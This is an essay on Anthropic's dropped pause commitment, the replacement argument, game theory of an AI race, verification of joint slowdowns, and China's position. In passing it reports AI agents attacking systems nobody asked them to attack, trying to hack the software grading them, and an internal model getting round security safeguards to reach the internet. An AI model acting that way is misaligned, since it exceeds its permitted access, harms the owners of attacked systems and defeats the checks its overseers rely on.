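In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Once a model gained certain capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. If the company couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

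*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception but still required an actual rival. The company might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

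On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the claim that pH′ is greater than H. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

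The collective action problem can't be the whole explanation, because the old exception already covered much of it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception if a careless rival caught up. Still, it is reasonable to prepare for a likely problem, since a company that waited until rivals had overtaken it would be rewriting its rules under pressure.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were released before such studies finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable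 state hackers was "currently not possible".

These difficulties are real, but under the original policy a company that couldn't make a model safe was supposed to stop. Failing to meet a safety standard is a reason to continue only if somebody worse would otherwise take over, so the case for continuing still depends mainly on the replacement claim.

### When Anthropic would still stop

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August, so the July version still appears to be in force.

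In Appendix A of that version, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

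If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

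In terms of the formula, Anthropic promises to hold back when p is low or when its rivals are careful enough to keep H′ low. It does not promise to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, or when it can't tell whether one is, and it admits in the appendix that it often won't be able to tell. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

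Another part of the policy requires more evidence. Anthropic may decide that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk and still justify going ahead, partly because its own systems add relatively little. If so, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. This should make it harder to assert the replacement claim without checking it. Anthropic still describes the risk from other companies' systems as "unavoidably posed". That may be true from the position of a single company, but five companies could each say the same about the other four, and all five would carry on.

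These rules may soon matter. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators had already called it plausible that the models of July had met it, though they agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

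### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but they came to accept it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which they think was the best option. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that its new risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

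If they are right about that, losing the promise in February mattered less than it seemed to. But they say the promise was also useful because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny, and a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved others to act. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them.

Anthropic's own account of its influence supports that worry. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, p and H′ depend partly on what Anthropic does. Success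 would also weaken the case for staying in the race, because more careful rivals would do less harm in Anthropic's place. Amodei could reply that those rivals would become less careful again if Anthropic left.

Others complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once considered its closest ally.

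Amodei is not necessarily a hypocrite for calling for a slower race while his company runs in it. George could likewise have taken the job, opposed chemical weapons in public and worked slowly. But the colleague's argument depended on George being less zealous than the other man, so it would make little sense if George became the most productive researcher in the laboratory. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that the company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

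Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan notes that its shares rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't think a short delay would ruin the company.

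Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Over six generations of models, the waits would total 84 days.

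Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is an argument against all American companies stopping while China continues, but a much weaker one against Anthropic stopping alone. If its American rivals are only a few months behind, they would take its place and the United States would keep its lead. To justify staying in the race on these grounds, Anthropic would have to show that OpenAI or Google would do markedly more harm in its position, which it can't do by appealing to what China might do.

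## Could rival companies and countries slow down together?

If every serious competitor slowed down at once, none could take another's place. Amodei ruled this out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a deal.

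The remark about companies repeats the replacement claim, which doesn't apply to a joint slowdown. Amodei more or less grants this, since he then imagines that all the democracies' companies have stopped. His case therefore depends on authoritarian governments, in practice mostly China's. He reports that no enforcement mechanism exists and admits he can't think of a way round the problem. "Fundamentally" is too strong, because both statements could be true in January and out of date a few years later.

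Amodei also allowed for "a slight moderation". Democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The democracies could then use that lead to build AI more carefully, with their own companies working under a common legal framework. If this plan worked, authoritarian countries could not continue at full speed even if they wanted to. The obstacle he described was that policymakers in Washington had largely rejected even export controls and light regulation because there was so much money to be made.

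### When racing pays

Whether rivals can slow down together depends on what each would gain by cheating. Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or race. The table shows one developer's score for each outcome, on an invented scale. The same scores apply to the other developer with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A developer earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down if its rival slows down, and 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer would do better by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

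Now suppose the winner might well lose control of what it had built. Winning alone is then worth less, say 2.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If both developers are slowing down, neither now has any reason to cheat. But if one expects the other to race, it should still race too. This is an assurance game, and the result depends on whether the developers trust each other. Let q be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing down earns 3q on average, while racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so slowing down is better if q is above 50%. Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. With five developers, any one of whom could spoil the slowdown, each has to count on four others. If each of those four is independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that they all do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so racing is better.

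Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This sounds more like an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma such an assurance would only make racing more tempting.

Which game the rivals are in depends largely on whether the winner could control its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that agree that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may come soon and would be immensely powerful. The "dominance" camp expects whoever builds it first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while the "extinction" camp expects people to lose control of it. If winning is worth 4 with a controllable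 system and nothing with an uncontrollable one, a 5% risk of losing control leaves an expected score of 3.8, and racing is still the better choice. A mutual slowdown becomes stable once the risk exceeds 25%; at 40%, for example, the expected score from winning is 2.4. If one government puts the risk above 25% and its rival puts it below, the rival will race and the first government will have to decide whether to follow.

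In an assurance game, people can start a race by believing that it is unstoppable. Two laboratories might each gladly slow down if the other did, but race because their managers have both heard that the other will never stop. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that the forecast was right. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI policy, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if nobody was yet seriously running one. In his January essay, Amodei recognises the mechanism in another setting, calling the conviction that AI will doom humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

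If the game really is a prisoner's dilemma, slowing down together requires changing the scores, not just people's beliefs about each other. Verification can do that. Suppose undetected cheating earns 4, but the other developer goes back to racing as soon as it detects cheating, leaving both with 1. If d is the chance of detection, cheating earns an average of 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. This is less than the 3 earned by cooperating once d exceeds one third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of violations and still deter cheating. But they have to detect violations before the cheat gains a decisive lead, because after that it is too late for the other developer to respond by racing.

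### Checking that the others have stopped

In June 2026, five months after Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, the research institute at his company, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, which said it would be good for the world to have the option of one. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. They worried that AI might soon design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

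Lawfare, a website on law and national security, took this to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt its most lucrative products. That reads a little too much into "expect", and the condition depended on verification systems that nobody had built.

Favaro and Clark explain why a verified joint pause would be hard to arrange. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites, as a sign that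 verification is possible in principle. But they add that such arrangements took decades to build, and that AI is developing too quickly to leave that much time.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* objects, under the heading "Why the AI race can't slow down", that Anthropic is proposing an extremely complex process of arms control. The process would be extremely complex, but that doesn't show that a slowdown is impossible.

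Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a fuller case against the proposal. It argues that companies could announce a slowdown but keep developing AI in private data centres, and that no independent body exists to check. It adds that arms treaties usually cover weapons that change slowly, whereas AI could advance by several generations during the negotiations, and that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI.

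The worry about negotiating time is serious, though a treaty could limit computing power instead of naming particular models. The worry about start-ups is weaker, at least for now, because few of them have the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. An agreement could therefore leave most of them alone until training became much cheaper.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful. They considered rules for AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips, and identified six largely independent ways for governments to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Three independent checks that each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat would together have about a 66% chance, roughly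 twice what the example above requires. However, some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested, and the researchers thought it needed significant further research before governments could rely on it.

### Amodei changes course

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable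 swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
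2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

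This is a bigger change than the word "pacing" suggests. In January Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so an extra year or two could double the wait, which is hard to reconcile with "a slight moderation". He had since become more worried about going fast. He still had no answer to the problem of China, but he now treated the democracies' share of the slowdown as worth pursuing before the rest was settled.

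Other companies responded quickly, and the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Besides Anthropic, Martin names OpenAI, Google and xAI. He also describes the pressure on them to keep going, with OpenAI and Anthropic both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. AI stocks fell that week.

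### What came of it

President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies for four layers of checks on their work, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions future laws only vaguely, and Basu sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

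Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, the day Amodei disclosed Anthropic's own delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Two rivals slowed down somewhat without a binding agreement, which counts against the view that competition makes this impossible. But the delays were short, and OpenAI's followed a security failure.

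The companies still kept releasing new products. Basu reports that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, it announced a personal assistant and other tools meant to let AI do more on its own. The analysts at Fudan University noted that in June Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a week of its post about pausing. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered an outside group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that wanted to slow down may have been speeding up anyway because its own AI was doing more of the work.

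By early December, evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, but the companies had not agreed on any limit to the pace of progress. Legislators were starting to propose rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, as well as a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that covers catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. Some people in AI safety had already given up on a policy solution, a response that Hashim and colleagues call defeatist and premature.

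Campaigners for a pause never accepted that the companies' reluctance ruled one out. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter that asked laboratories for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, and called on governments to impose one if the companies would not act quickly. The institute's *Statement* (2026), issued after Anthropic's June post, acknowledges that nobody heeded the letter and warns of "a runaway to superintelligence that could threaten our shared human future". The letter's failure shows that the companies didn't want to stop. Because no government passed a law binding all of them, it is little evidence of what they would do under one.

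In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning the race, but he isn't campaigning for a pause. He argues that technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. In the tables, a large enough fine for racing would lower the 4 to below 3, and the companies would no longer have to trust each other's good intentions, but American law can't impose that fine on a laboratory in China.

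### Would China slow down?

A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance has a strong reason to keep developing it, and to suspect its rivals of doing the same. Amadori and colleagues describe how even a small lead might become permanent. Once AI does most of the research, the leader's AI would improve faster than anyone else's, so the gap would keep widening. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a great power may sign a treaty and cheat on it for years, even when it has much less to gain.

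China also has grounds to distrust American proposals. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips. To Beijing, this could easily look like a plan to keep China behind, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic". The analysts at Fudan University were also suspicious of the June post, pointing out that Anthropic had filed for its share sale three days earlier. But export controls need not rule out an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and still signed arms treaties with Moscow.

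Other people doubt that the two countries are in the kind of race that Amodei describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) contrasts the rhetoric of an AI race with the reality. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the strong version of the story has to assume, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He accepts that this could become true at some point. But a country can compete hard in AI without pursuing that kind of lead. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025, for example, was mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. Individual Chinese companies may be more ambitious, since the head of Alibaba has called human-level general AI Alibaba's primary objective.

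Chinese officials also seem to worry about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists among future risks that AI might seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, released a year later, again warned of losing control. The framework is only guidance, and a country can worry about a risk and still race. But if China's leaders share the committee's concern, they have less to gain from winning alone, and the assurance game describes their position better.

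The United States may also be able to slow down somewhat without China's consent. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. That argument supports a delay no longer than the American lead, and most pause campaigners want a longer one.

So far the American government has shown little interest in a joint slowdown. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not restrict AI training. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down calls for cooperation, even though his summit with Xi Jinping had made progress. China might well have refused a serious offer, or accepted it and cheated, but no American president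 has made one, so the claim that China would never agree remains a guess.
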